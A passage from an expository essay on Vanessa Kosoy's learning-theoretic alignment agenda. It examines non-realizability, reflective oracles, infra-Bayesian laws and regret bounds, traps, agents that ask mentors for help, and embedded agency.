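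But whether they do depends on the prior. In a related example, each agent cares only about the current round and gives a prior probability of α to the hypothesis that the other player will copy its move. The rest of its prior gives endless mutual defection a probability of m. The agents end up cooperating if α is greater than m/(1 + m) and defecting if it is smaller. If m is 10%, the threshold is about 9%.

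An aligned AI would also have to deal with people and other companies' AIs, and nobody can give all of them the same prior. So neither successor answers Kosoy's objection in the case that matters most for alignment.

### Predicting an agent outside the class

A follow-up from 2026 makes more progress by asking for less. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a single predictor that has a reflective oracle but faces data that may come from outside its class. Suppose the data obey a partial rule, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a 1 at each point. The limits may be 0 and 1 at many points, in which case the rule leaves those bits completely open. The theorem bounds the predictor's total error:

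expected sum of (distance from the forecast to the permitted range)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × (K + C).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 100, the predictor would miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, no matter how much data it saw. The bound holds for every process that obeys the rule, including uncomputable ones.

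So reflective Solomonoff induction learns the 80% in the earlier example of random even bits, whatever the odd bits are. As Kusum notes, whether ordinary Solomonoff induction does too remains an open question.

In the proof, Kusum constructs a rival that copies the predictor's forecasts but moves any forecast outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Each correction gives the rival an expected advantage of at least twice the square of the distance moved. But the oracle makes the predictor's own forecasts available to programs in the class, so the rival is in the class too. The predictor therefore gives the rival some weight, which limits the rival's total advantage. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction because its class doesn't contain hypotheses built from its own forecasts.

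Suppose that Bob cooperates with probability at least 90% whenever Alice has just cooperated. The theorem implies that Alice's forecasts will come to respect that lower bound without any coordination, even if Bob uses a different oracle or is a human with no oracle.

The result covers only prediction. Alice learns what Bob does on the path that play takes, but this can reveal very little about other actions, as it did for the players who believed that any deviation would be ruinous. The predictor also still needs an oracle, which a real computer can only approximate.

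More importantly for the objection, this result covers a non-realizable problem. Bob isn't in Alice's class, and the theorem guarantees only that she will learn the rules he obeys. Kusum describes these rules as incomplete models, a notion that Kosoy formalized in 2017, before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy's theorem covers a much wider range of incomplete models but uses a forecaster built for the purpose, whereas Kusum's applies to a version of Solomonoff induction and bounds the error. The research programme began by building realizability into the theory, but it now has a result that doesn't need it. This is also the result that holds up best against the objection about sharing an oracle.

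### Naming a program without running it

In a partial concession, Kosoy allows that an agent can hold the hypothesis "the world runs program P" without being able to run P. This suggests a way to include other agents without an oracle. She told AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is easy to compute, because every hypothesis they work with is easy to compute. An agent that can refer to programs without running them doesn't need that belief.

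This works only if the world is computable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that this isn't a fair assumption for AIXI, since it would exclude worlds that contain other AIXIs. But every AI that people can build is a program, so the assumption is much more reasonable for real agents. Naming programs also removes the need for coordination, because Alice and Bob can each name the other's program, whatever it is, without having to run it.

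But to choose between heads and tails, Alice still needs to know what Bob's program will output. She can't learn that from its name, so the regress has become a question about the result of a computation.

The same difficulty can prevent an agent from learning. Suppose a screen shows a 1 on turn t if the number of primes below 2ᵗ is odd, and a 0 if it is even. A few lines of code describe this rule, and for the first few dozen turns the agent can check it by counting the primes. By turn 200, the count is far beyond any existing computer, so the agent may know the exact rule and still predict the screen no better than chance.

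Suppose the agent also considers a second rule, which agrees with the first up to turn 150 and gives the opposite result afterwards. To tell the two apart using Bayes' rule, the agent must calculate the probability that each rule assigned to what the screen showed, and it can't do this after turn 150. So although the true hypothesis is in the agent's class and has a substantial prior probability, the agent can't use the data from every later turn that would identify it.

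The concession weakens Diffractor and Vanessa's claim that the setting for artificial general intelligence is "necessarily" non-realizable. If the world is computable, a theory of alignment can assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about the external world, without assuming anything known to be false.

Being right about P doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. If P implies that a certain action ends in disaster, the agent will avoid the action only if it assigns enough probability to P having that result, and it may not. To guarantee good behaviour, the theory must therefore also limit how wrong the agent can be about computations it can't carry out. Kosoy counts this as non-realizability, while others would call it logical uncertainty and treat it as a separate problem. Whichever label is used, the agent's class still lacks the whole truth about what programs output.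 The necessity thesis therefore survives, but as a claim about everything the agent's decisions depend on, including mathematics.

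## Does infra-Bayesianism meet the standard?

The main idea of infra-Bayesianism is that an agent could use hypotheses that describe only part of the world if no usable hypothesis can describe all of it. Kosoy wants a theory of alignment to give guarantees in non-realizable settings, so the test of her own framework is how far it gives them.

### Laws and worst cases

Suppose an agent watches an endless stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence no computer could generate. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every bit, so a Bayesian's hypothesis class contains the truth only if one of its hypotheses is also right about the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a *law*, can specify the even bits and leave the odd bits open.

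Formally, a law allows a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution over streams whose even bits are all 0. A set of distributions is a *credal set* if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that this requirement loses no generality, because adding the boundary and the mixtures never changes the worst case.

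The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward across the distributions the law allows, and picks the policy with the highest value. Researchers often picture the worst case as the work of an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and does as much harm as the law permits.

Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. On an even bit, betting on 0 wins under every distribution the law allows. On an odd bit, a bet on either value loses $1 in the worst case, while declining loses nothing. The agent therefore bets only on the even bits and earns $550 over 1,000 bits, whatever the odd bits are.

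Bob, who lost money to the predictor Omega, could protect himself in the same way. If his law left open which question Omega asks, the worst case would be what Omega actually does, so Bob would decline the bet. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that laws also let an agent believe that parts of the world are too complex for it to compute, or not computable at all.

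### Updating without abandoning a plan

The agent also has to learn from what it observes, and the obvious method fails. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player gets $1. Otherwise, the player learns only that it isn't yellow, guesses red or black, and gets $1 for a correct guess.

Before the draw, a player who plans to guess red will win if the ball is red or yellow, which has a probability of at least 1/3. Planning to guess black is better, because the player will then win if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3.

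Now the player hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the player applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the player abandons the plan, even though the player made it for this situation.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by tracking what the agent would have earned in the cases it can now rule out. Aryal and colleagues explain that each distribution carries an extra number for this amount. If yellow had probability y, the extra number is y. Guessing red is then worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 in the worst case. Guessing black is worth (2/3 − y) + y, which is always 2/3, so the player sticks with black. When a law allows only one distribution, the method gives the same results as ordinary Bayesian updating.

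### Two arms and two laws

An agent can have many laws in its hypothesis class, each with a prior probability. It values a policy by averaging the policy's worst case under each law, weighted by the laws' probabilities. As in Bayesian learning, a law loses weight when the agent sees something unlikely under it.

Suppose the agent's only law is that arm A of a slot machine pays one coin with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B with a probability of 0.5. The worst case is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent plays B. The law allows A's probability to change on every turn, so a long run of payouts from A wouldn't change the agent's choice. In a similar example from Aryal and colleagues, the agent never switches arms, however well the other arm has been paying. Their defense is that an adversary could make an arm look attractive and then lower its payouts once the agent switched.

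The class could also contain a second law, which puts A's probability of paying between 0.7 and 0.9 and B's at 0.5. If A in fact pays with probability 0.8 on every turn, both laws are true. The agent's regret under a law is the gap between what it earns and the most that any policy could be sure of earning under that law. Low regret therefore means earning at least about 0.5 coins a turn under the first law and at least about 0.7 under the second. A learning agent needs low regret under every law in its class, so it has to try arm A and end up earning at least about 0.7.

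Appel and Kosoy (2025) state this in general form in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. An agent with low regret under every law earns, on average, at least roughly what the most favourable true law guarantees. The agent doesn't have to know which laws are true. If A's probability later dropped to 0.4 permanently, the second law would be false, and the agent would have to notice and go back to B.

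The guarantee depends on how precise the true laws are. It is 0.7 with these two laws, although A actually pays with probability 0.8. Adding the law "A pays with probability exactly 0.8" would raise the guarantee to 0.8.

### The theorems so far

The basic theorem is that classes of bandit laws are always learnable. In a bandit law, the allowed outcomes depend only on the current action. The proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the same agent as the classical proof. This agent mostly plays the action with the highest average reward so far. Murphy can mislead it by making a bad action give high rewards for a while, but the agent switches once that action's average falls below the reward that the best action guarantees.

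Kosoy also proved that classes of finite-state communicating laws are learnable. These laws can have hidden states, but the agent must be able to get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. Both theorems describe the limit as the agent's lifetime grows, and neither bounds how fast the agent learns.

Kosoy proved a rate at which regret grows for bandits that may have infinitely many arms. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents take a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. A law can specify the average total without specifying the split. From the laws it hasn't yet ruled out, her algorithm picks the one that guarantees the highest reward and repeats the best action under that law. Either the agent earns what the law guarantees, or it gathers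 evidence that the law is false. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over N turns grows as √N, so 100 times as many turns produce only ten times the regret.

The theorem assumes that each law constrains only the average outcome, through equations; that the reward function is convex and doesn't change too steeply with the outcome; and that a limited number of parameters describe all the laws in a linear way. The restriction to equations excludes laws such as "this arm pays at least 0.7", which is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple classes of inequality laws often have poor regret bounds, though she doesn't spell out the argument. The two-armed example avoids this difficulty because, as Kosoy and Pathak note, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve the √N rate when there are finitely many arms.

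Appel and Kosoy built a more general theory, in which one part of the agent makes forecasts and another uses them to choose actions. The forecasting part works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor that makes money if the law is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none can make money forever, and the odds eventually become consistent with every true law.

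This isn't quite enough, because a forecast can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. Suppose a true law puts an arm's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. An agent that relied on that forecast could choose badly. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

Their theory also covers reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. If each episode has H steps, and there are S visible states and A actions, regret after T episodes is at most about

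√(H² × S³ × A × T),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, it takes about 40 million episodes to bring the average regret down to 0.1 per episode, in a problem where the law guarantees at most 1 per episode.

The ten states are states of the law, not of the world. Within the limits the law sets, the environment's behaviour can depend on the entire history. A law with ten states can therefore be true of a world with 2^100 states, which no ordinary ten-state model could describe exactly. This is the clearest advantage of laws over ordinary hypotheses.

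In return, the agent is compared only with the policy that has the best worst case. Researchers more often compare a learner in a changing environment with the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that, for some laws, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length. The weaker comparison makes learning possible, but the guarantee can hold even when the agent does much worse than it could have.

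Computation is a further problem. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for reinforcement learning isn't efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one with the same rate exists. Kosoy and Pathak present a polynomial-time algorithm with a √T rate for one kind of linear bandit, in which the possible actions form a ball and so do the possible outcomes. Their own algorithm had a rate of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

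Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no algorithm solves every case quickly. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. This is a natural case, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Finding the best action is then hard even when the agent knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

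Full reinforcement learning needs much more than this. An agent in the open world can't restart after every episode, sees only part of its surroundings and needs an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Kosoy's theorem on communicating laws covers hidden states and a single long run without restarts, but it gives no rate. None of these results shows how an agent can learn in a world with traps. Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working program for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, and it handles only problems with no lasting state and few hypotheses.

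### Realizability at the level of laws

All these guarantees require the hypothesis class to contain at least one true law. Kosoy and Pathak say explicitly that although each hypothesis describes only part of the environment, one of them must be correct about the part it describes.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) makes the same assumption in a simpler problem without probabilities. A learner predicts a set of possible next outcomes, and the prediction is correct if the set includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true law forbids. For a parked car, a correct set might include both staying put and pulling away, because the law leaves open what the driver does, but it could not include reaching full speed at once. Depending on the class of laws, the number of mistakes over N predictions stays bounded, grows roughly as √N or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy sets aside the case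 in which no law in the class is true.

A designer can always meet the requirement by including the law that anything can happen. That law is true, but it guarantees only the worst conceivable reward. The agent needs a true law that is strong enough to guarantee a worthwhile reward.

This is still much easier to meet than ordinary realizability. Kosoy argued that no class of hypotheses could be specifiable and learnable and also contain an exact description of the universe. A law only has to describe the universe partially, and people know many partial truths about the world. The requirement therefore no longer seems impossible, but nobody has yet produced a class of laws that people can specify, that an agent can learn efficiently, and that guarantees good results in the open world.

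Even a partial description is rarely exactly true. If a fault turns one even bit in a million into a 1, the law "every even bit is 0" is false. The designer can loosen it to "each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99.99%", which is true if faults are equally likely at every even bit. Appel and Kosoy do the same in one of their proofs when they "fatten" a law by adding every distribution within a certain distance of it. If the true distribution is close to some law, a fattened version of that law is true.

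Fattening weakens the guarantee, and over a long task the loss can be large. In the earlier example, the first machine earns 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently at each step, while the second earns 0.9 and never fails. Suppose a designer believes that neither machine fails but, to be safe, allows a 0.1% chance of failure per step for both. Over 1,000 steps, the law then guarantees about 632 from the first machine and 569 from the second. The agent chooses the first and earns 632 on average, when the second would have earned it 900.

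If the designer allows failure only for the first machine, the law guarantees 900 from the second and the agent chooses correctly. The designer doesn't need to know how often or why the first machine fails, but does need to know which machine might fail. So a law reduces how much the designer has to know, but applying extra caution evenly to everything can't substitute for the knowledge still required.

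### Square-free numbers, Morse code and a hot stove

David Matolcsi's examples of agents that fail outside their hypothesis class can also be used to test infra-Bayesian agents. Suppose an agent has the losses from his Morse code example, where it loses nothing for action X, one point for action Y, and ten points for each 1 it observes. Its actions don't affect what it observes. Suppose also that it has the flaw of playing Y for as long as its observations match the square-free sequence, which has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else.

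About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so if Murphy produces this sequence, the agent loses about 6.08 points a turn from the observations and one more from playing Y. Low regret doesn't rule out this flaw if the law also lets Murphy cause a bigger loss by showing more 1s. Exploiting the flaw is then not the worst case, so the flaw adds almost nothing to the agent's regret under that law.

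| Law | Loss per turn if Murphy shows as many 1s as possible | Loss per turn if Murphy exploits the flaw | Does low regret rule out the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 10 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 7.5 | 7.08 | No |
| Every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0 | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |

The third law is true of the square-free sequence, because no multiple of 4 or 9 is square-free. No finite-state machine can produce the sequence, but a machine that counts to 36 can express the law, so the law belongs to the class of finite-state laws. Matolcsi counts this as an improvement because an agent that learns this class can't have the flaw, while an agent that learns the corresponding class of ordinary hypotheses can. A law has to be precise to give this protection, and the true law in the second row, which leaves out only the multiples of 9, gives none.

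The Morse code example turns out much as it did for Bayesian agents. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior that favours laws under which the messages must appear and their promises must come true. If its other laws don't require messages, the agent has no other good explanation for them, because Murphy could do more harm by showing only 1s. It therefore believes the promises and keeps playing Y. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi expects such a prior might equally protect an ordinary Bayesian.

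His third example is an agent that has learned only that a hot stove burns its hand, and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Murphy would never have allowed such luck, so the agent's worst-case plans don't cover the situation, and it has no reason not to touch the stove.

To see why the guarantee permits this, suppose an agent loses 5 points a day if it touches the stove, and the law allows it to lose up to 10 a day from everything else. An agent that avoids the stove is guaranteed to lose no more than 10 points a day. If everything else actually takes away only 2, an agent that touches the stove every day loses 7. This is better than the guarantee, so its regret is low even though it touches the stove needlessly.

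A more precise law would help here too. If the class includes the true law that everything else takes away at most 2 points a day on average, an agent with low regret can lose no more than about 2 points a day, so it has to leave the stove alone. Matolcsi considers a series of such laws, with different limits on the average loss, but he finds a problem with the averaging. A law about the average over each day or each year is false in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer, like the blocks of heads and tails that doubled in length.

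A law about the average over the agent's whole life would have to mention how long that life is, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. To show why, Matolcsi imagines a law under which a stove can burn the agent only about half as many times as there are turns in its life, and after that turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching stoves.

He concludes that the guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments are so far "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory may be a step towards better ones. He wrote this before Kosoy and Appel published their regret rates, which show how fast an agent can reach the level that its laws guarantee. But the stove example concerns how low that level can be.

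### The cost of pessimism

Critics often complain that an agent that plans for the worst case will be far too cautious. People sometimes show this kind of caution too. Kosoy describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the second urn less, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, but a range does. If the probability of red is between 40% and 60%, the worst-case value of a bet that pays $100 is $40 for either colour. This shows that people sometimes reason this way, but it doesn't show that they should.

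Appel replies to the complaint with the example of a meteor. If a law allows a meteor to destroy everything whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case under that law. The law therefore doesn't affect which policy is best, and the agent chooses based on the laws under which its actions make a difference.

This works for disasters that nobody can influence. But suppose building a bunker uses up 5 points and would save 1,000 if the meteor came, and the agent gives a weight of 1% to the law that allows a meteor. The agent values the bunker's protection at 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, so it builds the bunker. The true chance of a meteor might be one in a billion, but the worst case under that law is that the meteor comes. To avoid this waste, the agent again needs a more precise law, one that limits the meteor's probability.

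Aryal and colleagues measured this drawback in a small experiment where agents chose between two arms. One arm paid a coin 70% of the time and the other 30%. Safe worlds had no other payoffs, but in risky worlds the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to its world being safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability for each.

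| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pessimism protects well against a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. An agent would lose the same amount by choosing the worse arm 99 times.

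However, the experiment provides little evidence about non-realizability, because both kinds of world were among the Bayesian agents' hypotheses. It compared good and bad priors, not complete and incomplete hypothesis classes. The infra-Bayesian agent's poor results in safe worlds also came from the design choice to treat "safe or risky" as a single open question. If its class had also included a separate law for safe worlds, low regret would eventually have required it to find out that its world was safe, at the risk of losing 1,000 coins. The designer's choice of which questions to leave open can therefore matter as much as the worst-case rule.

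A different objection applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's version of the theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its hypotheses describe which computations the physical world is running, and the agent's preferences are about those computations. The mathematics imposes what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, under which running one more computation can never make an outcome worse. If minds are computations, the agent can value an additional happy life but can't count an additional life of suffering as a loss, as most people would. The theory therefore can't yet represent an important part of human values. This objection doesn't affect the results on bandits and episodic reinforcement learning, which don't use this version.

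## Objection: other foundational problems matter more

Researchers who work on other dangers from AI can object that non-realizability is one problem among many, and not the most pressing. Even if infra-Bayesianism, or something better, eventually gave Kosoy every guarantee she wants for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth, an AI could still ruin something irreplaceable on its first day, need thousands of years to learn a short code, or understand the world perfectly and pursue the wrong goal.

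We can test this objection one problem at a time. First we suppose that the agent's prior includes the true environment (a "grain of truth") and see whether the problem goes away. If it does, it was a case of non-realizability. If it doesn't, we suppose instead that the problem is solved, and see whether the agent still has to deal with a prior that leaves out the true environment.

### Traps

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons on its first turn. In the first environment, the left button earns it a coin on every later turn and the right button leaves it with nothing. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The agent gives each environment a probability of one half, so its prior has an unusually large grain of truth whichever environment it is in. If it presses left with probability p, its long-run average regret per turn is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At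 least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no policy does well in both environments.

A single press tells the agent which environment it is in, but by then the knowledge may be useless.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments and describes how the usual guarantees avoid the difficulty. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or judge the agent only on what it could still have achieved after its earlier mistakes, as in the theorem about Thompson sampling. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much damage.

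David Matolcsi considers the problem of traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a realistic agent, and notes that infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to deal with it. Kosoy doesn't disagree, and told AXRP that how to handle irreversible actions is "a different question".

### Asking for help

An agent can't safely discover a trap by itself, so it has to learn about traps from someone else. In Kosoy's 2019 design, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor only has to always avoid traps and have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The agent acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have taken the same action.

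Ignoring constants, an agent that lives 10,000 times as long has a tenth of the average regret and makes only about ten times as many requests for help. But the theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and a list 100 times longer makes the bound on regret about 1,000 times larger. If the true hypothesis is missing, a deadly action may be safe according to every remaining hypothesis, and then the agent won't ask for help.

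*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that needs much less knowledge of the world. The agent starts with no hypotheses about how the environment responds to its actions, and assumes only that what works in one situation works nearly as well in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. The agent asks its mentor whenever a situation looks too different from those it has asked about before.

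The agent's average regret and its rate of asking the mentor for help both provably shrink towards zero, even with traps and infinitely many possible situations. Regret here is the gap between what the agent earns and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap on its first turn gets no credit for doing as well as it can afterwards.

Progress can be extremely slow, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound halves only when the agent has 2^(2n + 2) times as many turns. That is 16 times as many when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

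Realizability is also still assumed in a smaller role, since the mentor's policy must belong to a class the agent knows. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which Plaut and colleagues compare to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem. The problem is harder still without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose only option when unsure is to decline to act. If everything it encounters is far from what it knows, it has no safe way to explore, and its average regret can't shrink to zero.

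*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) contains the result that bears most directly on non-realizability. The agent in the paper earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever the average reward it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn what its mentors can do.

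Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on almost every turn the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better. This theorem assumes that the true environment is in the prior. They also prove a safety theorem, that the agent is never the first to cause an event E when it acts for itself, as long as L is at least 2^(K + C). Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant.

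The safety proof needs a prior so broad that whenever something easily described happens for the first time, the agent must take seriously the possibility that disaster follows. The proof doesn't use the prior weight of the true environment, so an ordinary Bayesian agent can provide this guarantee against irreversible harm even when the true environment is missing from its prior.

This approach has serious drawbacks. If K + C is 40, L has to be about a trillion. With that L, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit on how many turns the agent may hand over out of pessimism is almost 8 × 10¹⁶. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also avoids good surprises as carefully as bad ones, so it won't bring about anything new that its mentors couldn't achieve. The mentors themselves must never cause the disaster, even when they take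 over in a situation the agent has created.

### A forty-bit password

A world without traps can still take far too long to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal that accepts a password of n bits. The agent types one bit at a time, earns a reward if the whole password is right, and otherwise starts again. The agent knows these rules and gives every password the same probability, so its hypothesis class includes the true environment. It still needs about 550 billion tries on average to find a 40-bit password, which is over 17,000 years at one try per second.

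Kosoy had hoped for a guarantee that the time to learn an environment grows modestly with the length of its description and the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In the password game, both grow in proportion to n, while the number of tries doubles with every extra bit. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has to type each guess.

She proposes changing the guarantee. Since nobody could infer the password from anything else, she would treat it as random, like a die roll, and expect the agent to learn quickly only the part of the environment that has some structure.

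Computational hardness is a separate problem, and a grain of truth doesn't remove it either. If the environment may contain traps, even approximating a Bayesian agent's best policy is NP-hard, and this holds when the agent has only a few hypotheses, each deterministic with few states.

Limited computing power contributes to non-realizability by restricting the size of an agent's hypothesis class. It isn't the only cause, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and its hypothesis class still can't include another AIXI.

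### Malaria that nobody reports

Most theories of learning assume that the agent can observe its reward. But people care about things they never observe. Kosoy's example is the number of people who suffer from malaria.

Suppose an AI runs a village's malaria programme and sees only a monthly report that always shows zero cases. In one world, the report is accurate. In another, the clinic has stopped testing, and people fall ill every month. Nothing the AI can do would make its observations differ between the two worlds. It can buy mosquito nets for 10 points a month, which prevent harm worth 100 points if people are falling ill and are otherwise wasted.

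Both worlds are in the AI's class, and it predicts every report correctly, but its odds on the two worlds never change. If it buys nets in a fraction q of months, it loses an average of 10q points a month in the world where the reports are accurate and 90(1 − q) in the world where they aren't. Whatever q is, it loses an average of at least 9 points a month in one of the worlds. The AI can change its decision every month, so there is no trap.

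The obvious fix is to buy the nets if they are worthwhile on average across the two worlds. This is sensible, but Kosoy objects that it gives no guarantee for the world the AI is actually in. She wants a theory in which an agent's values can refer directly to things like illness. Such a theory would also have to cover what Demski and Garrabrant, in their survey, call an ontological crisis, when an agent finds that the terms of its goal don't match the real world.

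### Simple for whom?

Kosoy's next problem is *Cartesian privilege*. AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that describe its own observations briefly, whereas physicists look for short descriptions of particles and fields. Equations for the colour of each point on a physicist's retina would be very complicated. To derive an agent's observations from the laws of physics, a hypothesis also has to specify where in the universe the agent is.

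Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits to describe and the agent's location another 500. A false hypothesis might put the agent somewhere much easier to describe, such as a simulation built around it, and need only 1,400 bits. If the two hypotheses have predicted the same observations so far, the agent favors the false one by odds of 2^100 to one. The true hypothesis is in its prior, but has far too little weight to affect its actions. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that hostile simulators could exploit an agent like AIXI in this way, and Kosoy credits his argument with leading her to list the problem. Her answer, infra-Bayesian physicalism, came with a problem of its own, the monotonicity principle, though a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports "a seemingly satisfactory solution" to it.

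Kosoy also wants to know which systems count as agents and what they are trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't tell from that alone what the person is trying to do. Kosoy proposes scoring each pair of a goal and a prior by how well the system's behaviour fits it, minus a penalty if the pair is contrived. A goal that rewards a person for doing exactly what they do would fit perfectly, but the penalty would cancel the gain. She expects no goal to stand out for a rock, and she hopes that the best goal for a capable agent is close to unique. An early version of that conjecture turned out to be false, though other versions may be true.

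### Four problems or one

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from the fact that an agent is part of its world. They compare Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They divide Emmy's difficulties into four:

- *decision theory*, or how to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world
- *embedded world-models*, or how to model a world bigger than oneself
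- *robust delegation*, or how to build a more intelligent successor that respects one's goals
- *subsystem alignment*, or how to keep one's own parts from working against the whole

Demski and Garrabrant list non-realizability as one of several problems under embedded world-models. They think their four problem areas share one root, but they identify it as embeddedness, not non-realizability.

One of their examples from decision theory is a good test because the agent has the complete source code of itself and its world. It can take a $5 note or a $10 note, gets whatever it takes, and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

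Given enough time, this agent takes the $5 instead of the $10, because it can prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent proves this, it takes the $5. The part about the $10 is then true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that about a statement, one can prove the statement itself, so the agent eventually finds the proof.

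Nothing is missing from the agent's description of the world, so this is hard to count as non-realizability. Kosoy could reply that real agents don't meet problems in this form. She explained on AXRP that she asks what an agent would learn if it played the same game many times. An agent that occasionally tried the $10 note would soon notice that it was worth more.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows, such as whether a certain huge number is prime. Demski and Garrabrant list it separately from non-realizability, where the true hypothesis is missing from the ones an agent considers. But Kosoy sees the problem of an environment too complicated to describe exactly as "in some sense the problem of logical uncertainty" in different words.

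Which of them is right depends on whether the grain of truth has to cover mathematics as well as the external world. If it does, one of the agent's hypotheses must give the correct output of every program. No computable hypothesis does that, but an agent that somehow had such a hypothesis could learn mathematics by running programs and updating on the results. Its logical uncertainty would then be ordinary uncertainty, like uncertainty about the bias of a coin. So Kosoy's classification holds, given her broad use of "non-realizable".

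A solution to logical uncertainty would not necessarily be enough for Kosoy. Garrabrant's logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Kosoy objects that its guarantees cover beliefs rather than achieving goals, and that they don't ensure a useful rate of learning.

Kosoy also regards an agent's reasoning about itself as a special case of non-realizability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Those actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the class never contains the truth about the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter considered an extremely simple world, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and each reward copies the last action. Using Lattimore and colleagues' theorem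 about copied bits, they proved that for some sequences of actions the agent's forecasts never settle on this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

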